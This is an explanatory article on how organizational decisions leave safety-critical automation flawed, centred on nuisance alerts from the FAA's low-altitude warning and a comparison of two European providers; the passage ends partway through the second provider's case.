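# Organizational causes of flawed human–automation interaction in safety-critical industries

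## What the problem is and the ideas used to explain it

Human–automation interaction is the way people work with automation, meaning machines and programs that sense, warn, decide or act in a person's place or alongside one. In aviation, railways, chemical plants and other industries where a mistake can kill, automation often has faults that somebody has already noticed, such as an alarm that sounds for no reason or a gauge that sticks. Researchers have mostly looked for the causes of flawed interaction in the design of the equipment and in the minds of the people who use it. A smaller body of work looks at decisions that organizations made, sometimes years earlier, about what to buy, what to fix and whom to tell. These organizations include employers, manufacturers, contractors, regulators and accident investigators.

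In an invented example, an operator works nights in the control room of a cold store whose refrigeration runs on ammonia, a poisonous gas. The ammonia alarm goes off two or three times a week, usually when a truck idles near the loading bay. At first the operator sent someone to look every time. After four months of finding nothing, the operator now silences the alarm and checks later, if the night is quiet, though nobody has said to ignore it. The supervisor knows about this, the maintenance contractor mentions the alarm in its reports, and the manufacturer has a letter about it on file, but nobody has replaced the alarm.

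The operator is the person who uses the automation in live work, and the service provider is the company that runs the cold store. The alarm has a known anomaly, meaning a fault or misleading behavior that at least one responsible organization had recorded before any accident. Rozzi's doctoral thesis on an air traffic control alarm, *The Organisational Precursors to Human Automation Interaction Issues in Safety-Critical Domains* (2015), uses the term organizational precursors for conditions in management, purchasing, regulation or design that are far from the control room but affect what happens there. Some precursors are inter-organizational, meaning they arise between organizations, as when the contractor and the manufacturer each assume the other is dealing with the alarm.

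Who can fix the alarm depends on why it sounds. If damp has corroded the sensor, the alarm is broken, and a technician can find and repair the fault. But if the sensor is reacting to exhaust fumes as its specification allows, a technician will find nothing to repair. The operator will keep getting what Rozzi calls nuisance alerts, which the operator finds irrelevant and distracting even though the system works as specified. Automation that works as specified can also mislead silently, for instance when an aircraft's flight computer carries out a long programmed sequence in a mode that the pilots do not realize is active. A different problem arises if the manual omits a limit that the manufacturer's engineers know from laboratory tests, such as that a heavy dose of ammonia saturates the sensor and makes it read zero in the worst leaks. Neither the operator nor the employer can then learn of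 the limit from ordinary use.

### Interface, design process, organization

Rozzi compares three ways of explaining such trouble. The oldest comes from human–computer interaction, the study of how a person or team interacts with their equipment. Its best-known findings concern trust. Operators who trust automation too much hand over more and more of the work, lose practice, and may lack the skill to take over when the automation fails. Operators who get too many false or irrelevant alarms react slowly to real ones or stop reacting, and the cold store's staff are heading that way. Other researchers in this tradition study whole workplaces. They found, for example, that the paper strips on which air traffic controllers note each flight also let colleagues see the state of the traffic at a glance, so new equipment can damage cooperation that its designers never noticed. This research helps diagnose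 a bad fit between people and machines and redesign the machine, but it does little to explain why the cold store kept the alarm for months after people complained.

Engineers and safety specialists more often look to the design process, from the first concept until the equipment is retired. On this view, a misleading alarm is a process failure because the developers did not find out what users needed, or did not apply what they found to the product. The reviews of real projects that Rozzi collects give this view a good deal of support. Human factors specialists, whose job is to fit equipment to people, tend to join after the main decisions have been made. Contractors sign off safety tasks without knowing how these affect the rest of the system. Staff come under pressure to reclassify a safety problem as a workload problem. Some development teams leave advisory systems, such as alarms, out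 of the safety analysis because they assume that a device that only advises cannot cause an accident.

Design teams and regulators also rely on risk models, which are formal estimates of what can go wrong and how often. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backward through its possible causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where one is enough. Suppose that people in the cold store are harmed if there is a leak AND no evacuation, and that evacuation fails if the detector misses the leak OR the operator dismisses the alarm. If a leak occurs once in a hundred years, the detector misses one leak in a hundred, and the operator dismisses one real alarm in a thousand, the yearly probability of harm is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about once in 9,000 years. If months of false alarms have raised the dismissal rate to four in ten, the probability is 0.01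 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4), or about once in 250 years. Both calculations use the same tree, and an analyst who has never watched a night shift has no reason to choose the higher dismissal rate.

A failure-effects table works in the opposite direction, listing each component, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the system, usually with ratings for severity and likelihood. Because the analyst normally considers one failure at a time, they can easily miss combinations of failures and components that mislead people without failing. A safety case is a structured written argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a design meets an agreed level of safety. Companies often prepare one because a regulator requires them to show that a system is safe to operate.

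An investigator using the design-process approach can establish that the human factors specialist came in too late, but explaining why the company accepted this on project after project requires studying the company itself. Rozzi therefore turns to research on organizational safety, which distinguishes a sharp end, where pilots, controllers and other operators handle the hazard directly, from a blunt end, where managers, engineers, regulators and manufacturers set the conditions for that work. Rozzi notes that this research was meant to explain disasters, and that hardly anyone had asked whether the same mechanisms leave operators with bad automation in everyday work. Applying its theories to a nuisance alarm therefore needs its own evidence.

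### How danger builds up unnoticed

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner used public inquiries into three major disasters to identify features they had in common. These included rigid institutional beliefs, decoy problems that drew attention away from the real one, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and a tendency to play down danger as it emerged. Turner placed these features in an incubation period, during which warning signs accumulate unnoticed until some event sets off the disaster and the old beliefs collapse. The signs go unnoticed because people in an organization share assumptions about which hazards matter, and they explain away a sign that does not fit or file it where nobody will connect it with the others. When several organizations hold the same assumption, they share a blind spot.

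Turner developed the idea in the 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. In *Disaster Incubation*, Ansell repeats the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's summary of how warnings fail: nobody has the information, people have it but do not appreciate it, nobody puts the pieces together, bad news does not reach senior managers, or the organization has no category for the information. At least the second, third and fourth apply to the cold store. Turner also wrote that, after a disaster, the inquiry's recommendations turn a confused problem into a well-structured one, which helps people to absorb it. This must also make the earlier signs look clearer than they were to people at the time.

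This doesn't explain why experts sometimes study a warning closely and still carry on. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied this question through the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) retells the history from the archives. In 1981 engineers found unexpected O-ring damage, analyzed it, judged it acceptable and believed they had fixed the cause. The next flight showed no damage. When damage recurred, they had a precedent for accepting it, along with increasingly sophisticated tests suggesting that a second ring would hold if the first failed. Over several years they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because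 nothing terrible has followed.

Vaughan found that people were mostly following the rules, inside a program that had promised Congress it would nearly pay for itself. Press accounts at the time had described managers who knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Organizational structure also hid what people knew, an effect Vaughan calls structural secrecy. On the eve of the launch, 34 people at three sites conferred by telephone. The contractor's engineers advised against launching in the cold. Their managers took the discussion off the line, overruled them, and came back with a recommendation to launch. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that others had been preparing to cancel. The cold store operator's habit of silencing the alarm would be normalization in Vaughan's sense if the supervisor and the contractor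 wrote the alarm up month after month and passed it as acceptable, but not by itself.

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, focused more on the origins of the bad conditions. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguishes active failures from latent failures. Active failures are errors and violations by front-line staff that do immediate harm, while latent failures are decisions whose bad effects stay dormant until a local event triggers them. For example, a senior executive might cut a budget, which leads a training department to teach too little. An operator who is under strain and lacks the right knowledge then does something unsafe, and the remaining defenses do not catch it. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens resident in a body. Disciplining the operator addresses only that unsafe act,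 and the poor training continues to cause others.

Reason supported the argument with an industry analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes, of which Reason attributed only about 8% to operators. It classed 52% of the causes as human performance problems, and 16% of those problems were failures to follow procedures. That single category makes up about 8% of all root causes, which matches Reason's figure. Counting miscommunication or lack of knowledge against operators would raise it. Even so, deficient procedures and documents were the largest group of human performance problems, at 43%, and a further third of all root causes were design deficiencies.

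Reason argues that managers leave such conditions in place because of the feedback they get. Spending on production brings fairly certain results quickly, while spending on safety brings, at best, an absence of accidents, which might have been luck. When managers do get bad news, they may blame careless operators. Reason uses a scale from the sociologist Ron Westrum to rank how organizations respond. An organization can punish the person who reports a problem, or keep that person on but dispute the report. It can repair the one device involved but deny that the problem goes any further. Only the better organizations treat the report as a reason to reform the system.

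The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a slower drift toward unsafe work that requires no bad decision. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models work as bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Management pushes for efficiency to avoid economic failure, while staff prefer less effort and so push away from overload. Both pressures move work toward the safety limit, and because people constantly try small variations in how they work, they drift that way without intending to. Layers of defense make the drift harder to see, because the failure of one layer has no visible effect. How close one department is to the limit also depends on which precautions other departments have relaxed.

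### Coincidence, drift and prevention

Reason and Rasmussen disagree about how the final combination of failures comes about, and both wrote about the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Reason described a bizarre combination of active failures, made worse by management pressure to keep a tight schedule. Rasmussen argued that the combination was no coincidence, because decisions about harbor design, cargo, passenger numbers and scheduling had all responded to the same pressure on costs, and if one trigger had not released the accident, another would have. This disagreement matters for fault trees, because multiplying probabilities, as in the cold store sum, is legitimate only if the failures are independent or the analyst has allowed for the links between them. For example,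 a tight budget can weaken both defenses at once by postponing the sensor's service and leaving one person alone on the night shift.

A more basic disagreement is over whether accidents can be prevented. The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are built into certain technologies. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains the reasoning. Every large system has small faults all the time. In a complex system, with many parts that interact in ways nobody planned, a few of these faults will eventually combine unexpectedly. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread too fast for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that fed the cooling system. The backup valves were shut, and a hanging tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck,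 and its indicator misled the operators. None of these faults was remarkable beforehand. Perrow concluded that "the Normal Accident cannot be prevented" and that the only complete protection is not to build some systems. Extra safety devices may make matters worse, since they add parts that can interact.

Turner's position is nearly the opposite of Perrow's. If warnings preceded a disaster, somebody could in principle have acted on them, however hard that is in practice. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common, and did not count Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents.

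Researchers around Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts answered Perrow with counterexamples, among them American air traffic control and navy aircraft carriers, which did dangerous work for years with very few disasters. They credited expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let the people who know the work make decisions. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both sides. Perrow had placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners crashed very rarely. He had also conceded in a footnote that his classification might partly reflect accident records, which would make the argument circular. But air traffic control does not refute Perrow, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled,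 with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the particular design, and that engineers can often remove a hazard without adding complexity. Their position seems better supported than the claim that whole industries are bound to have accidents.

Vaughan's comparison of NASA with air traffic control also gives some grounds for hope. Congress kept both short of money, but from the 1990s controllers had a formal say in new equipment, and at a new radar center near Boston they got a badly planned control room rebuilt. Two cases cannot settle much, and as Vaughan acknowledges, the shuttle was experimental while airliners are a standardized technology.

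Downer adds a class of accident that fits neither side. In 1988 a large section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The designers had divided the skin into small panels so that any tear would stop early, and engineers had good reason to believe that inspections would catch cracks in time. They were wrong, because tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into a single long crack. Engineers could not have found the mistake by applying the accepted theory more diligently. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, and argues that engineers can learn from such accidents in a way they cannot from Perrow's chance combinations.

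The dispute is narrower when the anomaly was already known. Somebody had recorded the fault, so it was foreseeable, although the circumstances in which it kills may not have been. Reason similarly argued that nobody can foresee all the local triggers, but that people with enough access and knowledge of the system can assess the latent failures in advance. He also said this idea would fail if investigators could recognize latent failures only once they knew which accident to explain. That possibility is hard to rule out from accident reports alone because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge past signs as clearer than they were once the outcome is known. Letters, maintenance logs and complaints written before the accident are better evidence.

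## Nuisance alerts in American air traffic control

One alarm in American air traffic control, the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW), was the subject of many letters written before accidents. It alerts a controller when an aircraft is too close to the ground or soon will be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bought the alarm, sets it and writes the procedures for responding to it, because the agency both regulates American aviation and employs most of the controllers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, can recommend changes to the FAA but cannot order them. From 1981 to 2006, the NTSB repeatedly wrote to the FAA about controllers who did not respond to the alarm.

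The alarm was developed in response to a crash in December 1972. Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was approaching Miami when its crew became preoccupied with a landing gear light that had failed to come on and did not notice that the aircraft was sinking toward the Everglades. A controller saw a low altitude on the radar display and asked the crew how things were going, but did not mention the altitude. The crash killed 101 people. The NTSB then asked the FAA to add a low-altitude warning to its radar systems. Rozzi recounts that the FAA hired the Univac division of Sperry Rand in 1974 to write one as an add-on to existing equipment. Los Angeles got the first in 1976, and by 1977 all 63 major airports with that radar system had it.

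### An alarm for a rare event

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), an FAA study by Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, describes how the alarm works. A grid covers the area around the radar, and each cell has a minimum altitude chosen to clear the terrain, buildings and antennas in it. Near an airport, the radar updates an aircraft's position about every five seconds. The program projects the flight path forward by a fixed time, and if any projected position is too low, the aircraft's label on the display changes to show an alert. In some control rooms a tone also sounds. The controller then has to look, read the altitude, decide what to do and call the pilot. The pilot has to understand the message and act on it, and the aircraft needs time to climb. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that the whole sequence takes 20 seconds or more.

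The fixed look-ahead time forces a compromise. If it is long, the program issues alerts even when the pilot was about to level off anyway. A shorter time produces fewer of these alerts but leaves less time to prevent a crash. Since a missed alert can lead to hundreds of deaths and a needless one takes up a few seconds of attention, designers set such alarms to go off on fairly weak evidence.

Even a very good detector gives mostly false alerts when the hazard is rare. Suppose one approach in 10,000 is dangerously low, and an alarm sounds on 99% of the dangerous approaches and 1% of the safe ones. In a million approaches, the alarm sounds on 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so about 1% of the alerts controllers hear are true. Perfect detection would add one more true alert. To make half of the alerts true, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from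 1% of safe approaches to about 0.01%.

They could also define the hazard more broadly, a method Allendoerfer and colleagues found in research on collision warnings for cars. If the alarm were meant to catch a milder deviation that occurs on one approach in a hundred, the same detection and false alarm rates would make half of the alerts true. But very few of those deviations would have ended in a crash, so a controller might still consider most of the alerts a nuisance.

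This arithmetic covers only alerts raised when there is no danger. Allendoerfer and colleagues list other kinds of nuisance alert, including those about a problem the controller is already solving, those about a colleague's aircraft, and repeats of an alert the controller has already dealt with. A more accurate detector would not remove these, because the program is already working as specified.

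### Twenty-five years of letters

Rozzi's first study covers 1977 to 2006. It classifies the problems with the MSAW that the NTSB raised in its recommendation letters, then compares the NTSB's and the FAA's reasoning on the changes that the FAA refused. The NTSB makes its recommendations without weighing their cost, so the FAA assesses whether each one is feasible and usually replies within 90 days. Further letters may follow until the NTSB closes the matter and decides whether the FAA's response was acceptable.

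Rozzi found nine separate concerns. Eight of them came up in one letter each:

- Some sites had no MSAW.
- Some towers had no MSAW speaker, although tower controllers spend most of their time looking out of the window.
- At one airport the radar system stopped processing the warning when it received poor signals.
- The zone in which the program monitored approaches was in the wrong place.
- An approach control center and a tower had different settings for the same risk.
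- The warning left out aircraft flying under visual flight rules, even in an emergency.
- The areas in which staff had switched the alarm off were too large.
- Somebody had covered a speaker with masking tape, and the FAA had no check that caught it.

The remaining concern, that controllers did not respond to alerts, came up in five letters. Rozzi attributes the difference to the kind of fix each concern required. A technician can install a missing speaker, but nobody had a simple remedy for controllers' reactions. Nuisance alerts were not among the nine concerns, even though the FAA excluded visual flights and switched off the alarm in certain areas to reduce them. Whoever taped over the speaker probably had the same motive.

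| NTSB letter | Changes requested because controllers did not respond |
|---|---|
| 1981 | A distinct tone for the MSAW, heard only by the controller concerned; faster flashing on the display |
| 1984 | A distinct tone; compulsory relay of alerts to pilots |
| 1990 | A distinct tone; a tone for the controller concerned only; faster flashing |
| 1997 | Faster flashing; a tone for the controller concerned only, with a way to silence alerts from other positions; a role for the supervisor |
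| 2006 | A complete redesign of the alerting method; fewer nuisance alerts |

Rozzi counted 13 recommendations in these letters: 10 on the alarm's display and sound, two on procedure, and one on nuisance alerts. (The count includes one 1997 recommendation twice because it asked for two changes.) The NTSB did not ask for fewer nuisance alerts until July 2006, nearly thirty years after the alarm went into service. In that letter, *Safety Recommendation* (2006), the agency relied on 11 accidents, ten in which an aircraft had apparently flown into the ground under control and one midair collision. It also asked for alarms that would "reliably capture and direct controller attention", as Aviation Safety World's *In Brief* (2006) reported.

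### The tone and the relay to pilots

The MSAW shared its tone with the conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are getting too close. The NTSB argued that controllers heard so many useless alarms that they had learned to dismiss the sound. In 1984 it quoted a supervisor on the conflict alert: "you really don't pay attention to it 98 percent of the time". A controller with that habit might also dismiss an MSAW alert, so the NTSB wanted the two alarms to sound different.

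The FAA refused three times to add a second tone. It regarded the existing tone as only an "attention getter", meant to make the controller look at the display, where flashing text identified the aircraft and the type of danger. Because controllers had to look at the display before they could act, the FAA saw no benefit in a second tone.

The FAA was right about what a controller needs in order to act, but its answer assumes that controllers look at the display when they hear the tone, which the NTSB doubted. Rozzi found no mention of nuisance alerts in the FAA's letters on the subject. The NTSB's remedy, a distinct tone, would help if most nuisance alerts were conflict alerts, as the NTSB seems to have believed in 1984. But by 1990 it was writing that very few alerts of either type required any one controller to intervene. If so, controllers would probably have learned to dismiss the new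 tone as well.

The argument about when controllers should warn pilots began with nine aircraft that had descended too low on the way into Washington National Airport. The FAA's handbook told controllers to warn a pilot if, in their judgment, the aircraft was unsafely close to the ground. The NTSB wanted to remove that discretion. It argued that an MSAW activation was a definite sign of danger, that a controller who judged wrongly would defeat the alarm's purpose, and that pilots should make the decisions about their aircraft's safety. The FAA replied that tower controllers could see at a glance whether an aircraft was clear of obstacles, and passed on the alert if the aircraft was out of sight. It added that warning pilots who were in no danger could make the warnings seem less urgent.

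Rozzi concludes that the agencies understood the alarm's purpose differently. The NTSB treated it as a "hazard resolver", which should trigger a fixed response without any assessment by the controller. The FAA treated it as an "attention director", which prompts the controller to assess the situation. Assumptions about the alarm's role are Rozzi's first organizational precursor because they determined which changes each agency asked for or resisted.

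Both ideas depend on the rate of nuisance alerts. Compulsory relay makes sense only if nearly every alert is justified, since pilots would otherwise receive the nuisance alerts too. With the numbers in the example above, they would hear roughly a hundred nuisance alerts for every real one. Leaving the judgment to controllers can work with a higher rate of nuisance alerts, provided that controllers still check every one. It therefore seems odd that the agencies argued for so long about tones and procedures before either proposed making the alerts more accurate.

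Rozzi also finds a contradiction in the NTSB's position, since the agency described the alerts as mostly useless when it wanted a new tone and as reliable when it wanted compulsory relay. The dates weaken this criticism somewhat. In 1984 the NTSB blamed the conflict alert for the nuisance, so it could trust the MSAW without contradicting itself, and its last letter about compulsory relay dates from January 1986, well before it complained about both alarms. However, its 1981 letter had already objected to repetitive alerts without exempting the MSAW. Rozzi acknowledges that official letters record an agency's settled position and not the discussions behind it, and could not establish why the NTSB changed its approach in 2006.

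### How the FAA switched off the warning at Guam

While the agencies corresponded, local staff were reducing nuisance alerts in their own ways. On the night of August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In its 2000 report, the NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by deliberately inhibiting the MSAW at Guam.

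The warning at Guam originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. Because it produced too many nuisance alerts, FAA staff installed new settings that switched it off within 54 nautical miles of the radar, leaving only a ring one mile wide, far out over the ocean. The settings were in use from 1995, and FAA evaluators who visited that year noted that the warning was inhibited, but nobody restored it. According to the NTSB, a simulation with the original settings produced an alert 64 seconds before the impact, about three times the minimum that Allendoerfer and colleagues give for a controller, pilot and aircraft to respond.

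The NTSB had already warned the FAA about this kind of setting in 1990, after USAir flight 105 descended too early in an area where the MSAW was inhibited and no alert sounded. The FAA had created the area to avoid alerts about aircraft that were descending normally. The NTSB believed that better settings could restore some protection in such places. The FAA therefore had the general problem on record from 1990 and the specific problem at Guam from 1995.

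Suppressing an alert may still be justified in some cases. After the Guam crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to shrink the areas where alerts were inhibited, and Allendoerfer and colleagues call the reluctance to suppress alerts reasonable, because failing to warn of a real danger can be so serious. But they think leaving a stream of nuisance alerts in place may be the greater risk. They propose suppression that works like a snooze button, so that the alert returns if the aircraft stays in danger or the situation becomes more urgent. They also want each facility to look regularly for places where nuisance alerts cluster and to correct the settings there.

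An exchange in their own recordings illustrates why this is necessary. A pilot asked a controller why flying an approach exactly as published set off low-altitude alerts. The controller explained that the grid had the wrong altitudes and that controllers had to pass on the alerts anyway, and added, "I don't know if or when they'll ever fix it." Controllers at that facility had diagnosed the fault, but pilots were still getting the useless warnings that the FAA had predicted in 1985.

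### Do controllers stop listening?

The dulled response that the NTSB blamed on useless alerts is known as the cry-wolf effect. Researchers tested for this effect only after 2006. In June of that year, a midair collision and a near miss with an antenna led three FAA vice presidents to request a study of controllers' alerts.

Allendoerfer and colleagues gathered computer records and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 MSAW alerts. The alerts came from en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. For each alert, the researchers checked whether a controller had said anything to a pilot or colleague that addressed the situation. If nobody had, and no operational error followed, they counted the alert as a nuisance. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) reports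 that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of MSAW alerts were nuisances in en route centers, compared with 44% and 61% in terminal facilities.

In 68% of the low-altitude situations that controllers responded to, they had acted before the alert appeared. If these late alerts are also counted as unnecessary, Allendoerfer and colleagues' estimate rises to 87% of MSAW alerts in terminal facilities and 97% in en route centers. The en route figure is based on only 46 alerts, and 85% of the aircraft involved were in special categories, such as military and training flights whose movements controllers had agreed in advance.

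These rates are good evidence that controllers get a great many useless alerts, but much weaker evidence of how those alerts affect controllers. If a controller missed a genuine warning and the pilot happened to climb in time, the method would count that warning as a nuisance. The sample also contained no operational errors for the researchers to examine. They relied on research in other fields for evidence that nuisance alerts do harm, including a study in which anesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating room alarms.

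In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested the cry-wolf effect more directly. They used radar tracks surrounding 495 conflict alerts at five en route centers to work out which alerts were true, and whether and when an aircraft changed course in response. About 45% of the alerts were false. Centers with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, as would be expected if false alerts taught controllers to ignore the system. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, which used 497 alerts and found 47% of them false, also reports that a higher false alert rate was not associated with more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert.

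This result counts against a simple cry-wolf explanation, but the study covered only five centers, and the comparison would not show an effect if false alerts had made controllers at all five equally less responsive. The study also looked at conflict alerts, and controllers may not respond equally well to low-altitude alerts. Keeping aircraft apart is an en route controller's main task, so the controller is usually watching the two aircraft before a conflict alert appears. A low-altitude alert may concern a single aircraft on an ordinary descent, which the controller has less reason to watch.

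The NTSB's 11 accidents include only alerts that came before crashes, not the far larger number that controllers handled well. They show that controllers sometimes fail to act on a true alert, but cannot show that nuisance alerts were the reason. On the available evidence, a general cry-wolf effect among en route controllers looks unlikely, but it is still unclear whether the MSAW's nuisance alerts have this effect.

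The shared tone remains a concern outside the United States. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace to be false, and suggests that where such an alarm sounds the same as the MSAW, controllers may come to disregard both.

### The Washington collision of 2025

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, near the Washington airport that had prompted the NTSB's 1984 letter. All 67 people aboard died, in what the NTSB called the nation's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the tower's conflict alert activated about 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange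 with another helicopter and responded about six seconds after the alert by querying the Army crew.

The controller did not ignore the alarm, but it sounded often in that tower. It was audible behind 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and replay data for the last 18 minutes show five activations. Controllers told investigators that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths or for conflicts they had already dealt with.

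This alert also looked routine because the helicopter crew had taken responsibility for seeing the jet and staying clear of it, an arrangement called visual separation. Allendoerfer and colleagues had listed visual separation in 2007 as a source of nuisance alerts, because the program cannot detect that pilots are keeping apart by eye. It issues the same alert whether the crew has the other aircraft in sight or, as in this case, does not.

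Three algorithms look for conflicts in different ways, but all produce the same tone and flashing letters, so the controller has to work out how serious the situation is from other information. The NTSB concluded that clearer cues about severity would probably speed up reactions to the most critical alerts, and it recommended that the FAA provide them. An FAA manager had testified that available software improvements could add colors or different sounds. Allendoerfer and colleagues, working for the FAA, had already recommended alerts graded by urgency in 2007. The NTSB's 2026 report cites their estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are a nuisance. It is doubtful that a graded alert would have saved the two aircraft, since 26 seconds is not much more than the 20-second minimum for a complete response.

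The FAA could have acted much earlier on its own records. Its radar data from 2018 to February 2025 contained 4,067 encounters in which an airplane came within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport, including 348 within 500 feet. The FAA had not used the data to count such encounters before the accident. Pilots had also filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. Some evidence suggests that tower staff had identified the site of the later collision as a hotspot and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but met resistance from the Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control.

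An FAA program also searched flight data automatically for risky events and sent them to the agency's staff for review. It generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that extends past the accident. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. Much like a controller receiving conflict alerts, the reviewers judged events one at a time, and nearly all of those events had ended harmlessly.

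The base-rate problem is less of an excuse for the reviewers than for a controller with seconds to act, because a safety office can add up years of encounters. A single close encounter is weak evidence of danger, but several thousand concentrated in a few places show that an airport depends heavily on pilots seeing each other. FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed these signs. The agency had no agreed measure of when two aircraft are too close, which made it hard to compare airports or follow a trend. The NTSB has asked it to define one and to publish the encounters in a database.

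## The same warning at two European air traffic providers

European service providers began installing the MSAW in the 1990s, almost twenty years after the FAA, so they had a chance to learn from the American trouble with nuisance alerts. In the second study of the thesis, Rozzi compares two of these providers under invented names. Alphasky has more than 5,000 employees and handles over 9,000 aircraft movements on its busiest days, and specialists regard its MSAW as one of the best in Europe. Deltasky, a small Eastern European provider with fewer than 1,000 employees and fewer than 3,000 movements, removed its MSAW within a month.

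Rozzi wanted one case of success and one of failure with the same kind of system. Between February and November 2009, Rozzi visited control rooms at both companies, collected internal documents, and interviewed 22 people at Alphasky, six at Deltasky, and seven outside experts.

### What Alphasky wanted from the alarm

Alphasky started working out its requirements in 1988 by surveying operational staff and consulting accident investigators. In the early 1990s an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on approach, the last of three such disasters, and the national investigation agency called for a ground-based warning as soon as possible. Senior managers decided in 1993 to install one and hoped to have it working in approach control centers by the end of 1995.

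The planners knew about the American experience and considered both of the roles that the NTSB and the FAA had disagreed about. They sided with the NTSB and decided that controllers should pass on each alert without assessing it, as "a reflex action informing the aircraft concerned". But the same internal documents also require every alert to be justified, a condition missing from the NTSB's letters on compulsory relay. Alphasky expected frequent false alerts to make controllers less vigilant and less confident in the alarm, so it treated accuracy as part of the job.

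### Tuning the alarm

At each new site, Alphasky adapts the alarm to the local terrain and traffic. Engineers record real flights there for a month or two and play the recordings through a first version of the alarm, which usually produces a great many nuisance alerts. An engineer then adjusts the settings and redraws the inhibited areas, where the alarm stays silent, to remove nuisance alerts while keeping the warning time as long as possible. Alphasky considers using real traffic important because an engineer who tuned the alarm on simulated flights might silence it where real aircraft get into trouble.

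The engineer decides which alerts are a nuisance together with some experienced controllers whom Alphasky permanently assigns to this work. They review a chart of the final approach that shows the aircraft tracks and the alerts. They call an alert necessary if the aircraft was seriously below the safe altitude, desirable if it was not but the controller would still have wanted to know, and unnecessary otherwise. Counting desirable alerts as justified broadens the definition of the hazard and so raises the share of justified alerts, as in the research on car collision warnings.

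Next, the engineers install the alarm at the site and feed it live traffic, but controllers do not see the alerts. The engineers refine the settings until false alerts fall to one a day. The alerts then appear on controllers' displays, but controllers do not pass them to pilots until the colleagues who helped tune the alarm find its performance acceptable. The process can take up to two years at a small airport in the mountains, where the terrain needs a more detailed grid and it takes longer to record enough flights.

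One false alert a day is a small burden for a control room but a looser standard than it sounds. That is 0.2% of approaches at an airport with 500 arrivals a day and 5% at one with 20. Suppose again that one approach in 10,000 is dangerously low. The busier airport would then have about one dangerous approach and 20 false alerts every 20 days. Controllers who relayed every alert by reflex would usually be warning pilots who were in no danger, unless desirable alerts greatly outnumbered false ones. Rozzi does not report how many alerts fell into each category or how many dangerous descents the tuned alarm missed.

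Alphasky's airport engineers can later propose new inhibited areas, but only a central design and validation team can approve them. Central approval might have stopped FAA staff from inhibiting the warning at Guam. Alphasky also has a national manager for safety nets, the European term for alarms of this kind, who brings problems to senior managers and secures money and staff.

The central team also writes the requirements for the manufacturer. According to a specialist at EUROCONTROL, the European agency for air navigation safety, Alphasky took the manufacturer's original software apart, improved it over a few years and handed it back. The manufacturer now sells the improved version to others.

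### What Deltasky bought

In 2003 Deltasky's radar and flight data systems, which dated from the early 1980s, were breaking down almost daily, a more urgent problem than low-flying aircraft. It signed a contract for replacements while refurbishing its control rooms and building a new tower. The manufacturer offered to include an MSAW in the package, and Deltasky accepted. The project manager told Rozzi that safety nets were "a side dish", and that the contract included only the acronym MSAW, without any requirements. One engineer had expected controllers to barely notice the new alarm.

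This was careless but understandable. The manufacturer was among the best known in the industry, and the project manager had visited another provider that used its systems. Compared with the radar replacement, the alarm looked like a minor feature that the supplier could set up alone.

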